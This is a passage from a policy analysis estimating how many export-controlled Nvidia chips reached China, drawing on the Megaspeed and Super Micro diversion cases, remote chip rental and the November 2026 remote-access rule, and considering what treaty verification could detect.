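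A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Using the midpoints of Epoch AI's discounts, about 150,000 H100-equivalents remain. A detection rate of 25 per cent turns this into roughly 600,000, a rate of 10 per cent into 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 per cent into 190,000. Epoch AI's own simulation gives almost the same range, so most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling nobody noticed. (Its main text puts the detection rate between 10 and 80 per cent, but a footnote has 10 to 60 per cent, which would raise the low figure to about 255,000.)

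The resale method estimates the number of smuggled chips from sales in the Chinese market, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers obtained without a visible seller, which it puts at about 18 per cent of the total.

This method builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The stock levels sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

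| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI, diversion method | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale method | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined figure is close to the resale figure even though Epoch AI gives the diversion method more weight. Both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them raises the middle value.

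The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't independent, because several cases appear in both. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a later summary of data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 1.25 million H100s. The summary appeared in December 2026, so the figure may include chips that arrived after Epoch AI's cut-off.

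Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If either allegation were badly wrong, the diversion estimate would change considerably.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Thairath Online, which summarised an investigation by Bloomberg, customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that the company imported about 136,000 chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. They were worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment at its sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. With an opening inventory of zero, the stock balance is

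136,000 received − 86,000 counted = 50,000 sold, stored elsewhere or missing

That is 37 per cent of everything the company imported. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the 50,000 chips at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because it thinks most of them were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Chips could be missing without having been diverted. Megaspeed could have sold some legally or kept them in a warehouse, and others could have arrived after Nvidia's count. Epoch AI therefore allows for between 0 and 50,000 diverted chips. A treaty would narrow this range by requiring the operator to report any chips it sells or otherwise disposes of, and having inspectors count the chips on a known date.

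A register would also have made the gap very easy to find. With 37 per cent of the chips missing, inspectors who asked to see seven chips chosen at random from the register would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Without a register, finding the gap meant comparing customs records from two countries with the manufacturer's count.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that Nvidia had also found no evidence of diversion. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census would help, but to settle whether chips were diverted, the firm would also need to trace the chips that had left.

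Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) gives most of the official chronology.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore begins investigating suspected false declarations in server purchases |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; US and Singaporean officers carry out an on-site check |
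| February 2026 | Singapore's police find too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive committed an offence |
| 16 November 2026 | The US government confirms a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on its trade blacklist |

Singapore's police concluded that the former chief executive had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role. They warned her and barred her from returning. The blacklisting requires exporters to get a licence before selling Megaspeed any US-controlled technology, and officials will normally refuse. Commerce justified the blacklisting by citing a "significant risk" of diversion. It didn't allege in the listing that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The day after the blacklisting, Singapore's prime minister said his country was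 still investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

The gap became public more than two years after Megaspeed was founded, and almost a year later neither government had publicly explained it. If all 50,000 chips had been diverted and could work together at 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than three days.

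### Super Micro and the pass-through company

The evidence of diversion is much stronger in the Super Micro case. US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the indictment, prosecutors trace only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025. They also allege that the intermediary couldn't have stored or used the quantities it ordered, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China.

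Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the intermediary was based in Bangkok and that US officials suspect the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers.

In October 2026, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun had allegedly helped with the replica servers, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

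Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes a report on a related case in Taiwan, where prosecutors indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents. If the charges are true, insiders helped falsify the manufacturers' sales records. A stock ledger depends heavily on those records for its opening inventory, so a verifier should check them against independent evidence such as customs data.

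The delay is harder to measure here than for Megaspeed. The traced shipments took place at least seven months before the indictment, but US officials had already put a hold on shipments to the intermediary, so they may have known about the problem long before the public did.

### Why the gaps surfaced late

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, so it often doesn't deal with the final user. Customs officers in each country see what crosses their own border. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that in March 2025, when Singapore was investigating servers that had gone to Malaysia, its law minister said he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination. Each organisation held part of the stock balance, but none was responsible for all of it.

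China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can also differ for reasons other than smuggling, since one country may record where goods were made and the other where they were last shipped from. The gap is still a useful lead, but Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, by which time some of the chips could have been running for more than two years.

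Other evidence has come from records unrelated to export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese tax invoices showing that a company called Sharetronic acquired about 300 servers containing restricted chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million. The invoices don't show who supplied the servers to Sharetronic.

Officials were also slow to act on what they knew. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before Commerce blacklisted it. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Commerce acted only after Congress applied pressure over a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, and after the Treasury Secretary publicly criticised the delay. President Trump defended the Commerce Secretary as careful not to upset China. A treaty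 verifier could face the same problem, because finding a gap doesn't help much if governments are reluctant to confront the operator.

Enforcement has become more active. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and several bills to tighten the controls may become part of the annual defence bill. But 17 is still small compared with the number of sellers in Epoch AI's model, most of whom are in China, where US prosecutors can't easily reach them.

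On-site checks don't always solve the problem either. Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation of one $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company because of its size, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Replicas and forged papers are designed to get past this kind of inspection.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could avoid most of these risks by renting. In 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls therefore didn't stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries that couldn't receive the chips without a licence. The practice was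 generally lawful, though other restrictions could still apply to particular customers or uses.

Megaspeed did this too, renting Nvidia chips to Alibaba. Its 86,000 catalogued chips could therefore all have been where they should have been while a Chinese company used some of them. Neither a perfect chip count nor technology that verifies a chip's location would have revealed that use.

Legally renting chips has the same practical effect as running unreported work on declared chips, since someone gains computing power that the rules were meant to deny them and no chip goes missing. But it is not chip-time diversion, because nobody had to report who used the chips or for what.

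Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented computing power, and there is no comparable estimate of how much Chinese companies have rented. BIS didn't provide one when it announced its new rule in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). In August, the agency was still working out how Chinese companies rented chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links this review to the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that had drawn attention to the practice.

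The lack of figures is unsurprising, because cloud companies hold the records and didn't have to share them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. The government has begun to ask for this in one narrow case. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies that receive advanced chips in China under licence to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

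The closest thing to an estimate of the rented volume is SemiAnalysis's count of the AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, which AIAIAI.FYI reports as $12.58 billion. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, that would buy about 6.3 billion chip-hours, or seven years of the imaginary fleet's time. This is only a guide to the scale, because the contracts may run for several years and some of the business may have nothing to do with Chinese customers.

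### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. It applies to later transfers and changes of use, so a data centre can't buy chips for a permitted customer and then freely offer them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already serve such customers have until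 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and a little over a year to reach 10^25. The threshold is nearly 50 times the 16 chips in MIRI's draft agreement, although the two rules have different aims.

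The threshold applies to a data centre, or to several that are linked and work as a unit. A customer who rented 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers might therefore stay below it with each provider and still have 7,500 chips. If the chips worked together efficiently, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days. Regulators might treat the sites as linked if the customer connected them for a training run. Morrison Foerster identifies how to add sites together as an important issue for public comment.

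The rule doesn't create a flow ledger because its threshold concerns how much computing speed a customer can use, not how many chip-hours it consumes. A licence also depends on what the exporter knows about the customer. Neither condition requires anyone to meter usage or check the workload. If a Chinese company rented chips through a shell company elsewhere, the provider might not find out who was using them.

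A second part of the rule again controls chips by location. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. This could reduce both smuggling and renting, because fewer chips would be available in the countries where much of the reported diversion took place, but it also affects honest customers there.

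How much the rule slows Chinese developers will depend on how much of their computing power they rent abroad. A developer that lost half its computing power would take twice as long between major releases if nothing else affected the timing, but releases also depend on staff, data and algorithms, so the real delay could be quite different. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies may respond by training models at home and using overseas chips for inference. That would make smuggled chips more valuable, because companies would need more computing power inside China.

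### What the record can't measure

The known smuggling cases don't show how many others succeeded. Epoch AI's detection rate of 25 per cent is a reasonable assumption, but it would be wrong for a treaty, because inspectors with a register would have better information and a government could hide chips on its own territory more easily than a broker in Bangkok could.

The cases also provide little evidence about false alarms. Megaspeed's 37 per cent gap looks very large, but it would be easier to interpret alongside the same comparison for cloud companies that nobody suspects. If customs data and site counts often disagreed by 10 or 20 per cent for honest companies, a verifier that relied on them would have to ignore gaps of thousands of chips.

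There is no detection record for chip-time. Until the November rule, most cloud companies didn't have to tell the US government how Chinese customers used their chips, so officials had no declarations to test or violations to count. The licence applications due by February 2027 may give officials their first systematic view of who rents large numbers of chips.
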